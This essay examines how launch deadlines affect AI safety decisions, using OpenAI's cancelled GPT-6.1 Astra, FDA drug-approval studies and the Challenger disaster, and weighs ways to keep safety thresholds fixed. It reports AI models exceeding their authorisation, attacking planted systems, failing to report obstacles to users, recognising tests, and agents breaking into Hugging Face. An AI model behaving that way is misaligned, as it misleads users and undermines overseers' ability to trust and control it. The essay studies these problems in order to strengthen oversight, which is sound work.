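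Some of this pressure discouraged caution. Trump had pushed back against slowing AI development, and Ha mentions a new lawsuit accusing OpenAI, Anthropic and others of illegally agreeing to slow down. A stock market listing gives a company reason both to look careful and to show investors new products. The Journal broke the story before OpenAI had announced anything, which is slight evidence that the cancellation was not a publicity exercise.

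The explanations are compatible. OpenAI probably would not have cancelled the launch without the bad results, but those results may have been enough only because OpenAI had little to lose by cancelling and was under scrutiny. The case would be much better evidence of a firm threshold if OpenAI had published it beforehand, or had cancelled a model it badly needed.

### GPT-6.2 Astra and the same criteria

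OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after the news of the cancellation. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the model was about as well aligned as GPT-6 Astra on most tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, it more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding product, that substantially reduced these omissions.

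| Compared with GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Staying within its authorisation | Worse | Fewer improper actions in workplace tests |
| Reporting its work | Worse | Worse in two tests of reporting obstacles |
| OpenAI's decision | Cancelled | Released |

The criteria overlap on reporting. If an agent delivers a financial summary without mentioning that it never found one of the accounts, it has misled the user about its work, which is the kind of fault Jain described. The criteria do not overlap on authorisation, where GPT-6.1 Astra had got worse and GPT-6.2 Astra seems to have improved slightly.

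Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI judged GPT-6.1 Astra on the same alignment tests it had published at the launch of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had been revising its alignment tests in September, so the versions may have differed. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a test called Blocker Deception, whose name suggests that it measures unreported obstacles. The 7 October report on GPT-6 Sol and Luna has a test of the same name, but the alignment section of the original GPT-6 Astra card does not.

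OpenAI may have treated overstepping authorisation as the deciding fault, in which case the two decisions are consistent. Reporting may also have declined less in GPT-6.2 than in GPT-6.1, or the new instructions may have brought it back to an acceptable level. OpenAI may also have applied a looser standard to a model it was keener to release. GPT-6.2 Astra was commercially attractive because OpenAI priced it 20% below GPT-6 Astra and said it scored 5.2 points higher on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). Without figures for GPT-6.1 Astra, none of these explanations can be ruled out, but the difference in authorisation is probably enough to justify treating the models differently.

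The Codex instructions are a weaker remedy than retraining because a customer who uses the model through another product may not get them, and the underlying tendency remains. Barez had warned in September that even training a model to do better on the tests where a fault appeared would not necessarily remove its cause. The improved scores also need some caution because the new model showed more signs of knowing it was in a test, according to the system card quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

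The cancellation may have delayed OpenAI's next flagship only briefly. If GPT-6.2 took the place of GPT-6.1, customers got an improved Astra between two and a half and seven weeks later than planned, depending on OpenAI's intended release date in October. A delay that short is a useful precedent for anyone inside a company who argues that a launch can wait.

### A bar set by the previous model

OpenAI explained the GPT-6.1 decision by comparing the model with its predecessor, which avoids having to choose an absolute threshold. Because both models take the same test under the same conditions, the company can see which one fails more often without knowing what a 19% failure rate means in ordinary use. Automated tests make the comparison quick enough to run shortly before a launch, and a sudden decline will stand out.

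A slow decline will not block a release if each model is compared only with its predecessor. Suppose a company releases a new model if its failure rate is no more than 10% higher than the previous model's, in relative terms. After seven releases that each use the full allowance, the failure rate is 1.1⁷, or about 1.95, times the original. A model line that began with a failure rate of 2% would fail 3.9% of the time, although every release met the bar. At one release every two months, this would take 14 months.

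A company that blocked every model that scored worse than its predecessor on any test would release almost nothing, because some scores fall by chance. Suppose a new model behaves exactly as well as the old one and both take ten independent tests. The new model will look worse on about half of them, and the probability that it looks worse on at least one is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%. The company therefore has to decide which declines matter. If it decides after seeing the results, its preferred launch date can influence the decision.

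A company could instead count only declines too large to be chance, but small declines are very hard to detect. It would need about 53,000 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a failure rate of 3.3% from one of 3% at the usual 5% significance level. OpenAI's replay of 54,218 coding tasks was large enough for this, but most alignment tests are far smaller. With 500 runs per model, the company would expect about 15 failures from the old model and 16 or 17 from the new one. It would reasonably conclude that nothing had changed, and it could reach the same conclusion seven times in a row even if the failure rate rose by a similar amount each time.

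The bar also depends on the previous model. A successor that attacked the planted systems in 40% of runs would have been a clear improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol, but because GPT-6 Astra scored zero, even a single attack by its successor counts as a decline. GPT-6.1 Astra may have been much better behaved than Sol, which OpenAI had been selling that summer. Cancelling GPT-6.1 at least meant that OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra. If GPT-6.1 had gone on sale, it would have been the natural comparison, and because it was worse at reporting its work, the decline in GPT-6.2 might have looked smaller or disappeared.

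GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level for hacking, so it can do more damage than Sol could when it exceeds its authorisation. A successor that exceeds its authorisation just as often, but can break into more systems, would meet the bar and still be more dangerous.

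## What deadlines did to safety decisions in drug approval and spaceflight

AI companies publish too little for anyone to compare their hurried launches with the rest. Drug regulators and NASA left better records. Researchers can look up how close to its review deadline each new drug in the United States was approved, and whether it later needed a serious warning. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, a presidential commission questioned the people who had argued over the launch the night before.

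### The review clock for new drugs

Until 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no time limit for reviewing a new drug, and critics complained that it was too slow. The 1992 Prescription Drug User Fee Act let the FDA charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted deadlines. It had six months to decide on priority drugs, which promised a significant improvement on existing treatments, and 12 months to decide on standard applications, cut to 10 months after 1997. The FDA aimed to meet the deadline for nine drugs in ten, and it could do so by either approving or rejecting a drug.

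KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that no law required the FDA to meet these deadlines, and that average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. But if the FDA missed the deadlines, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees that paid its staff, as Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) explain in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. Harm from a hasty approval was uncertain and might take years to appear.

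The deadlines changed the timing of drug approvals. Carpenter and colleagues estimated the chance that the FDA would approve a drug in a given month if it had not already done so. For priority drugs under the six-month deadline, that chance was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and by the eighth month it had dropped to about a twelfth of its sixth-month level. Before the deadlines existed, the chance was lower in the sixth month than in the fourth or eighth.

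### The dispute over drug safety

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, first linked the bunching of drug approvals before FDA deadlines to safety in March 2008, in a *New England Journal of Medicine* study with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn. They compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. They found that 14% of the near-deadline drugs later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label, compared with 3% of the other drugs.

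The FDA said it could not reproduce these numbers. Douglas Throckmorton, deputy director of its drug centre, added that the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Carpenter admitted omitting four or five black box warnings but said the FDA's own records had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gave his corrected figures as 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5% of 226 others.

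Those percentages amount to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. Chance would produce a difference that large less than one time in 100. But if four of the 13 drugs belonged in the second group, the rates would be 11% and 7%, and chance could easily explain the gap. The result therefore depends heavily on how drugs are classified, and the two sides evidently classified them differently. Throckmorton put most approvals near the deadline, while Carpenter's corrected count put only 28% there.

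To address some of the objections, the 2012 study of 337 drugs adjusted for the disease, the drug's novelty and priority status, the company's experience and the year. The odds of a new black box warning were 3.3 times as high for drugs approved in the two months before a deadline, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high. Withdrawals are rare, so the second estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 1.5 to 32.

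In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and the FDA economist Clark Nardinelli dispute this study as well. They say it left out obvious confounding variables and contained several clear errors. In their own cleaned data, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. A later study of drugs approved from 2001 to 2010 did find a link. Near-deadline drugs had 1.9 times the rate of later safety events, according to HealthDay's *Postmarket safety events for 32 percent of novel therapeutics*.

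The main problem is that difficult drugs take longer to review. A drug with puzzling trial results is more likely to still be under review as the deadline approaches, and might cause more harm later no matter how long the FDA spent on it. The study reported by HealthDay also found fewer safety events among drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days, which fits this explanation, since reviewers can presumably finish easy cases quickly and safely.

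Carpenter and colleagues suggest that deadlines do the damage at the end of a review, when the FDA settles the warning label and consults outside advisers. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff worried about rushing to finish labels. The agency also consulted its advisory committees less often after the deadlines took effect, though the evidence that this happened especially for drugs near their deadlines is weaker.

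More time would not have helped if reviewers could not have detected the problem. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017) found in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* that most of the easily measured facts in an FDA review did not predict later warnings or withdrawals. But a badly worded label is hard to measure, so their result doesn't rule out Carpenter's explanation. The association is probably real, but nobody has established how much of it comes from haste.

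### Deadlines that nobody imposed

AI companies usually set their own release dates, so the most relevant drug study may be one about dates with no official force. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) found that the FDA made 15% of its approvals in December, compared with the 8% expected if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Across regulators in Europe and Asia, the December share was 21%. Approvals also rose in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States, but not elsewhere. They rose before Lunar New Year in China, Japan and South Korea, but not in Western countries.

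No regulator in the study had a December quota, and the FDA's reporting year ends in September. Cohen and colleagues think reviewers were trying to finish pending work before a break, and that they leaned towards approval because people notice an approved drug at once but its side effects much later.

Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than drugs for the same disease approved at other times that year. The difference was even larger in years when an unusually large share of approvals fell in December.

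Cohen and colleagues also tested whether companies had timed their riskier applications to reach a busy office. They worked out when each US application should have been due, and drugs due in December had no more adverse effects than others. This is better evidence of haste than the deadline studies have, because difficult drugs have no obvious reason to cluster before a holiday. The evidence is still imperfect because drugs taken by more people generate more reports, although the US results held after an adjustment for sales.

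If hurried review caused the whole excess, it led to between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year in the United States and the European Union, by the researchers' rough estimate. They could not count the patients who benefited from quicker approval.

### The night before the Challenger launch

Morton Thiokol, a NASA contractor, built the shuttle's booster rockets in segments and sealed the joints with rubber O-rings. Cold made the rubber stiff and slow to seal. On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at the launch pad might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. On the coldest earlier launch, the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C), and hot gas had leaked past some of them.

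That evening Robert Lund, Thiokol's head of engineering, advised NASA by teleconference not to launch below 53°F. The report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident includes testimony about what followed. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, disputed the reasoning. The data were mixed, because a booster had also leaked, though less badly, on a launch at 75°F (24°C). Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers, conceded that he could not quantify the danger.

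Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about 30. Boisjoly and a colleague kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the senior executive in the room, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. At about 11 p.m. Thiokol told NASA that the evidence was inconclusive and recommended launching. Challenger broke up the next morning, killing all seven people aboard.

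Thiokol's executives used inconclusive evidence to support a delay early in the evening and a launch two hours later. They had reconsidered tests in which damaged O-rings still sealed, but the main change was in the burden of proof. Contractors normally had to show that their equipment was ready, but Lund testified that this time "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and that Thiokol could not prove absolutely that the motor would fail.

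NASA and Thiokol were under heavy schedule pressure. NASA had already delayed the launch five times, and Thiokol faced a $10 million penalty if its boosters caused a delay, according to The Public's Radio's *40 years after Challenger lingering guilt and lessons learned*. Thiokol's $800 million contract was also up for renewal that year. Mulloy reportedly asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. He told the commission that he had only been testing the contractor's logic. He said that NASA had no launch rule for joint temperature and that Thiokol was proposing to create one "on the eve of launch" after 24 successful flights.

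Mulloy had a point, because a limit first proposed the night before a launch and based largely on one earlier flight will look arbitrary. But NASA and Thiokol had known about the leaks for years and could have set a limit when no shuttle was waiting. Because Mulloy believed the cold broke no written rule, he treated the matter as settled at his level and did not mention Thiokol's objections to the officials who made the final decision. The commission thought those officials would very probably have postponed the launch if they had known all the facts.

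There was one written limit, but the two sides read it differently. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, understood that the boosters were qualified only down to 40°F (4°C). Mulloy replied that this figure applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald called that reading "asinine" because such a large mass of propellant would cool by only a few degrees even in extreme cold. Mulloy's reading allowed the launch and made the limit almost impossible to breach overnight.

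### How damage to the O-rings became normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan originally chose Challenger as a case of corporate misconduct, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. In 1996 she published a different explanation, which she called the normalisation of deviance. The joint was not supposed to leak, but the shuttle came back safely after each leak, and the people responsible gradually came to accept some damage.

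The commission's evidence supports much of this. In July 1985, after a seal failed on an earlier flight, NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches, its equivalent of a blocking evaluation. Mulloy then waived the constraint for six flights in a row, and the officials who approved the Challenger launch knew of neither the constraint nor the waivers. In practice, NASA was tracking O-ring damage rather than treating it as a reason to stop launches. Even Boisjoly, who argued hardest against the launch, presented a chart the night before it explaining why it was reasonable to keep flying in normal conditions.

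On Vaughan's account, most of the managers sincerely believed that they had a safety margin, because years of official reviews had supported that belief. A simpler explanation is that they knew the launch was too dangerous and gave in to the schedule, so braver managers or a later date would have prevented the accident. Waiting for a warmer day would probably have saved Challenger, but the next shuttle would have flown with the same joint. The two explanations are compatible, because a schedule can make people accept the first small leak, and their acceptance then makes it easier to keep to the schedule when a larger one appears.

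The shuttle's past success was also weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. Twenty-four safe flights are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a loss rate of up to 12% per flight, and none of the 24 had launched in such cold.

NASA changed its procedures so that a contractor's objections would reach the launch team. Seventeen years later, foam from the fuel tank struck the wing of another shuttle, Columbia, which broke up on its return to Earth. Foam had hit shuttles before, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. The Public's Radio quotes the investigators' finding that organisational barriers had "stifled professional differences of opinion". NASA was also determined to launch a section of the space station by 19 February 2004, and managers had received a screensaver counting down to that date. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought this schedule pressure might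 have influenced how managers handled an earlier foam strike, after which NASA kept flying.

### What carries over to AI releases

FDA reviewers do not sell the drugs they approve, yet their decisions clustered before deadlines and holidays. An AI company judges its own product and earns money by releasing it, so its staff probably feel more pressure to release. NASA is the closer comparison, because it both wanted the launch and judged whether the launch was safe.

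Thiokol still had more power than most people who test AI models. Hardy would not launch over its objection, so NASA's managers had to change the contractor's mind. METR, Apollo Research and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group have no such veto. Giving them one would help, but Challenger suggests that they would then be pressured to approve releases.

A company can also move its own date, which the FDA could not do under the fee agreement. That should make a self-imposed deadline less dangerous, but the December approvals suggest that people hurry even when there is no penalty for missing the date.

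Deadlines also affect the evidence differently in drug approval and AI. Drug trials typically last five to ten years and end before the FDA's review begins, so a review deadline mostly shortens the time for interpreting results. An AI release date also shortens the testing, so the drug-approval studies provide little evidence about dangers that testers miss because they are rushed.

Thiokol's engineers knew which part might fail, and they could recover the boosters after each flight and measure the damage. AI testers often don't know which behaviour to look for. Extra time is less useful when nobody has a suitable test, though testers may use it to invent one. Similarly, a longer FDA review cannot reveal a side effect that left no trace in the trials.

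Vaughan's explanation applies best to AI companies, because it depends on repeated launches and unclear warnings, and they have both. Apollo Research, for example, has warned that a model often recognises its tests. If a warning like this appears in every system card and nothing terrible follows, staff may start to treat it as a standard caveat.

AI companies can withdraw a model within about a day if it runs on their own servers, as OpenAI did with its sycophantic update, whereas the drugs in the study reported by HealthDay had typically been on sale for 4.2 years before their first safety event. Quick withdrawal makes some hurried releases much less harmful, but it can't undo an attack that the model has already helped someone carry out.

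Researchers could not yet repeat the drug studies with AI models. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as Carpenter's corrected one, they would need about 140 hurried releases and 140 unhurried ones, with the planned date and later harms recorded for each.

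## Ways to keep a threshold fixed as a release date nears

NASA waived a formal constraint on shuttle launches six times before the Challenger accident. AI companies may find their own rules just as hard to keep. A company may sincerely set a threshold and later prefer to move it because delay has become expensive and people disagree about the evidence. Economists call this a commitment problem.

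### How a sincere company changes its mind

Suppose a company decides in January that if its next model fails a certain test, it will delay the launch by six weeks to fix the fault. (The figures are invented.) It estimates that releasing a model that fails the test would have a 5% chance of causing $4 billion in harm, an expected cost of $200 million. It also expects each week of delay to cost $10 million.

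In the autumn, the model fails the test a few days before its launch. A rival has just released a strong product, so each week of delay now costs $40 million. Some staff also think the test is faulty and halve their estimate of the danger.

| | Expected harm from release | Cost of six weeks' delay | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | $200 million | $60 million | Delay, by $140 million |
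| Launch week, if staff trust the test | $200 million | $240 million | Release, by $40 million |
| Launch week, if staff doubt the test | $100 million | $240 million | Release, by $140 million |

The higher cost of delay is enough to reverse the decision, even if everyone still trusts the test. If delay still cost what it did in January, even people who doubted the test would wait. The table counts all the harm, whoever bears it, so a company that expected outsiders to bear most of it would be even more eager to release.

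Most of the extra cost of delay is business the company loses to its rival. The public loses much less, so it has little reason to want a different decision in the autumn. Doubt about the test is a better reason to reconsider, since the test may be faulty. Ideally, a commitment would let the company correct a bad test but not relax the threshold because a rival has launched. In practice, doubts about a test are hard to separate from commercial pressure, because a company that wants to release for commercial reasons can usually find something wrong with a test.

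### Waiting periods

A company can fix the length of testing in advance. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (Anna Wang, posting as annawang, 2026) proposed a legal minimum. A company would file a hash of each new checkpoint, which is a short code computed from the file, with an auditor. For a set number of days afterwards, it could use that checkpoint only for safety testing. Because any change to the file changes the hash, the auditor could confirm that the company later used exactly the version it had registered.

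The wait would start at 10 calendar days and might rise to 90, because some problems take longer to find, such as those that appear in very long tasks or among many agents working together. The rule would apply to any model substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait, and a company that wrongly claimed an exemption would pay a penalty. In an emergency, the auditor could let the company use one named checkpoint early, for instance to counter another model already causing damage. The company could keep training the checkpoint during the wait. Wang thought banning further training would lead companies to submit fewer checkpoints for testing.

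Registration would prevent the problem METR had with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, when it learned partway through which checkpoint was final. But it also gives a company in a hurry a reason to leave faults alone, because fixing one that testers find on day nine of a ten-day wait changes the model and restarts the wait. Wang mentions that the law could let the wait start from any sufficiently similar checkpoint, but then someone would have to decide what counts as similar.

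Ten days is also short. The 20 business days in the European Union's code of practice are about 28 calendar days, and miclchen quotes a 2025 evaluation standard, AEF-1, which says substantially novel systems often need at least that long.

Anthropic adopted a narrower kind of wait on 30 November 2026, as an experiment. For 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Häggström (2026) quotes the full pledge in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. The pledge covers only that use of the model and doesn't mention an auditor or a test the model must pass by day 14. A waiting period like this protects time for testing but doesn't determine what happens after a bad result. If testers found something alarming in the first week, Anthropic could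 keep the pledge and still use the model for that research on day 15.

Häggström, a critic of the AI race, calls the offer so inadequate that it almost leaves him speechless. He calculates that if Anthropic is six model generations away from losing control of its AI, six 14-day waits would add up to only 84 days. Amodei himself called the pledge a "first small step". He wants a law that would make every company wait 60 to 90 days and let an agency extend the period. Häggström objects that Anthropic should not make the longer wait depend on its rivals. Amodei's general answer to this kind of complaint is that when Anthropic adopts a practice and recruits say they joined because of it, other companies almost always become more interested in it.

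The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts that a 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid automation, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. The delays are modest because researchers would keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

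A wait that hardly slows AI progress could still greatly improve testing. UK AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, so two full weeks with a finished model would be a large gain if the company gave outsiders access for the whole period.

The six-week delay that Anthropic announced on the same day is a different kind of measure because it postponed pretraining, the first phase of training, for the company's next model. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, the main purpose was to gain time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and no security incident had prompted it. At that stage there is no model to test, so no result can block anything. The delay may leave the company better prepared, but it gives testers no extra days at the end, and they could have fewer if the launch date stayed the same.

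Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project's model suggests that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Amodei and the model can both be right, since he was describing what Anthropic gives up and the model estimates the public benefit.

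### Giving someone else the decision

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, made up of board members, can overrule the people running a launch. In September 2024 OpenAI said the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with state attorneys general that the committee could halt a release even if the model was within the company's thresholds. Zico Kolter, who chaired the committee, told the Associated Press soon afterwards that it could ask for delays, but he declined to say whether it had ever stopped a release, because its proceedings were confidential.

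The committee therefore has more formal power than METR, Apollo Research or the Safety Advisory Group, but outsiders can't tell whether it uses that power. The committee also depends on what managers tell it. The NASA officials who could have postponed the Challenger launch never heard about the engineers' objections. A committee that first sees the results after the company has announced a date will feel much of the same pressure as the executives.

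Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. They could help with the flow of information because they can see unfinished results and hear the arguments about them. Anthropic committed to the idea in September 2026 and has since begun working with such evaluators. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require embedded evaluators. Elon Musk suggested instead that rival companies test one another's models before release.

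Access to a model does not give evaluators a say in whether it is released. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", including a requirement that the company fix what they find. Rubio-Licht adds that a company whose model fails should have to make it safe or not release it.

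It matters a great deal whether an outside evaluator can only object to a release or must sign off on it. Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the experiments it needed would have taken too long. If Apollo could only object, the release could have gone ahead, since Apollo had found nothing seriously wrong. If Anthropic had needed Apollo's signature, the unfinished work would have delayed the release. A required signature makes too little testing time a problem for the company, much as a rule-out standard does. But evaluators know that a company that chooses and pays them can replace them for being strict.

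An industry-wide body would make it harder for companies to seek out a lenient tester. Rubio-Licht reports that in September 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body that would test advanced models before release. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises American stockbrokers. If the body held every company to the same tests and minimum period, a careful company would lose less business by waiting. In the invented example, the weekly cost of delay might stay closer to $10 million than $40 million.

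The companies would presumably pay for such a body and help write its standards, so they could keep the standards low. They might also face legal trouble, since competitors who jointly delay products can look like a cartel. A lawsuit already accuses several of the companies of illegally agreeing to slow down. Chinese developers might not join.

Amodei would give the government the final power to block the release, or even the internal use, of a model that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. He wants a well-defined process to prevent arbitrary decisions. Lifland supports the power but doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgements, because no one can yet measure these risks well. He still prefers giving the government this power to trusting companies to weigh the public's interest against their own.

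### California's law

Under Senate Bill 53, the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that breaks its own published framework or makes materially false statements about following it. In the invented example, the maximum penalty is less than the cost of one day's delay in launch week, so the fine alone would not change the decision, though the lawsuit and bad publicity might.

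The law also does little to keep a threshold fixed. A company may rewrite its framework at any time, and has 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it. On a plain reading, the company could loosen a rule, release a model under the new version and publish the change afterwards.

The law's supporters leave so much to the companies because early rules may lock in ineffective policies, while waiting leaves the public exposed. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, describes this dilemma. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions but requires them to disclose evidence that governments can check and use to write better rules later. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

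So far, enforcement has mostly concerned what models did during testing. California took no public action after the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its framework with GPT-5.3-Codex, an accusation OpenAI rejects. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier, broader bill, SB 1047. Scott Wiener, who wrote that bill, told Pho that the veto was a mistake.

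Attorney General Rob Bonta still announced a formal investigation into the incident in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice, 2026, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*). At about the same time, he said his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*).

In mid-November Bonta sued OpenAI. California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) also mentions deceptive safety claims. The legal concepts of public nuisance and deception long predate SB 53, so the case could succeed without settling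 whether a company may reinterpret its framework on launch day.

### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The code of practice is a voluntary way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template that draws mainly on the code. Under it, a company runs quick tests each time effective computing power doubles, after each phase of post-training and before new teams get access. It does a full assessment before any release. The company also defines at least one level of risk above that of its current models, with the safeguards for that level. A company that did this thoroughly would not have to write its safeguard standard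 with a finished model awaiting release, as OpenAI may have done with GPT-6 Astra. But the company still decides for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. If the company in the invented example had sales of $20 billion, it could be fined up to $600 million. The expected fine would exceed the $140 million it gains by releasing if it put the chance of the full fine above about 23%.

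The Commission has yet to impose such a fine. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the break-ins by their agents, though lawyers disputed whether the Act covered such incidents (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). In early December a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Formal investigations could open in December or January. The Act exempts research, and both companies' incidents happened during tests, so the Commission may have to argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of internal work.

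Neither California nor the EU has announced a penalty for releasing a model that failed a blocking evaluation, so a company deciding whether to release one must guess how likely a penalty is.

### Publishing the number and the test plan

A company can also make a threshold harder to move by publishing it as a number. METR's example framework puts a model in a higher risk level for hacking if it can solve, half the time, challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. METR does not claim that this level or its safeguards would be good enough. But readers could compare a test result with that number, which they can't do with a promise to reduce risk "sufficiently".

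A numerical threshold needs a test plan that specifies which models it covers, which checkpoint the testers will use, how many runs they will do, how hard they will try to elicit the ability, and how they will handle refusals and broken tasks. xAI published a clear limit on lying and then said the limit did not apply to a coding model. Anthropic registered its criteria in advance for one biology trial of Claude Opus 4.6, but not for its staff survey.

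Companies have a fair objection to publishing the full plan, because test questions can end up in training data and some describe dangerous work. They could instead file a hash of the plan with an auditor, as Wang suggests for checkpoints, and let the auditor inspect the plan after the tests. This would prove that nobody had rewritten the plan in between, but not that the test was any good, since a company can always commit in advance to an easy one.

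A safety margin can give a company the decisive result well before launch. Suppose the threshold is a 50% success rate, and the company's models usually gain up to eight percentage points in their last two months of training. The company could agree to act if a checkpoint two months before launch scores 40% or higher. It would then have time for repairs after a bad result, a delay would cost the company less, and people would have less reason to dispute the evidence. The margin will be too small if a model improves unexpectedly fast, so the company still has to test the final version. The company will also sometimes add safeguards to a model that would have stayed below the threshold.

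### The case for flexible thresholds

Some thresholds should change. If a law had barred the companies from changing their first frameworks, OpenAI would still be regrading models after adding safeguards, a method it was right to drop, and Anthropic would still be rushing its tests every three months. Staff may also be tempted to ignore a rule that nobody can correct, and they could then respect sensible rules less too.

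Delay also harms people outside the company. Amodei argues that AI will bring great medical benefits and reduce poverty, and that authoritarian states must not build the most powerful systems first. A six-week delay to a model that finds software flaws could leave defenders without it while attackers use other tools. These harms are hard to estimate, but a threshold that ignored them would sometimes do more harm than good. They are a better reason to choose the threshold carefully at the start than to move it in launch week, when the company's own losses are likely to influence the estimate.

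Supporters of iterative deployment argue that release reveals problems that tests miss, as it did with ChatGPT's flattery. Robinson objected that such failures grow with the models' abilities. OpenAI's model for long tasks also failed in ways that tests had missed, but staff found these failures during limited internal use, so the example supports staged release more than a quick general launch.

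A stricter rule on public release can also fail to reduce the larger danger. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a note from the AI Futures Project, warns against such delays unless the company also delays development and internal use. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) explains that employees may misuse an unreleased model, that the model may misbehave while working for them, and that thieves may steal its weights. If a blocking evaluation applies only to the launch, a company under pressure can postpone the product and keep using the model internally. Wang's proposal avoids this by starting the wait before internal use.

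A company could keep most of the useful flexibility by letting stricter thresholds take effect immediately but applying looser ones only to models it had not yet begun to train. If a test turned out to be broken while a model was awaiting release, an outside evaluator could approve an exception and publish the reason. The company could still loosen its rules a year early, but it would have to do so before it knew which result it needed to excuse.
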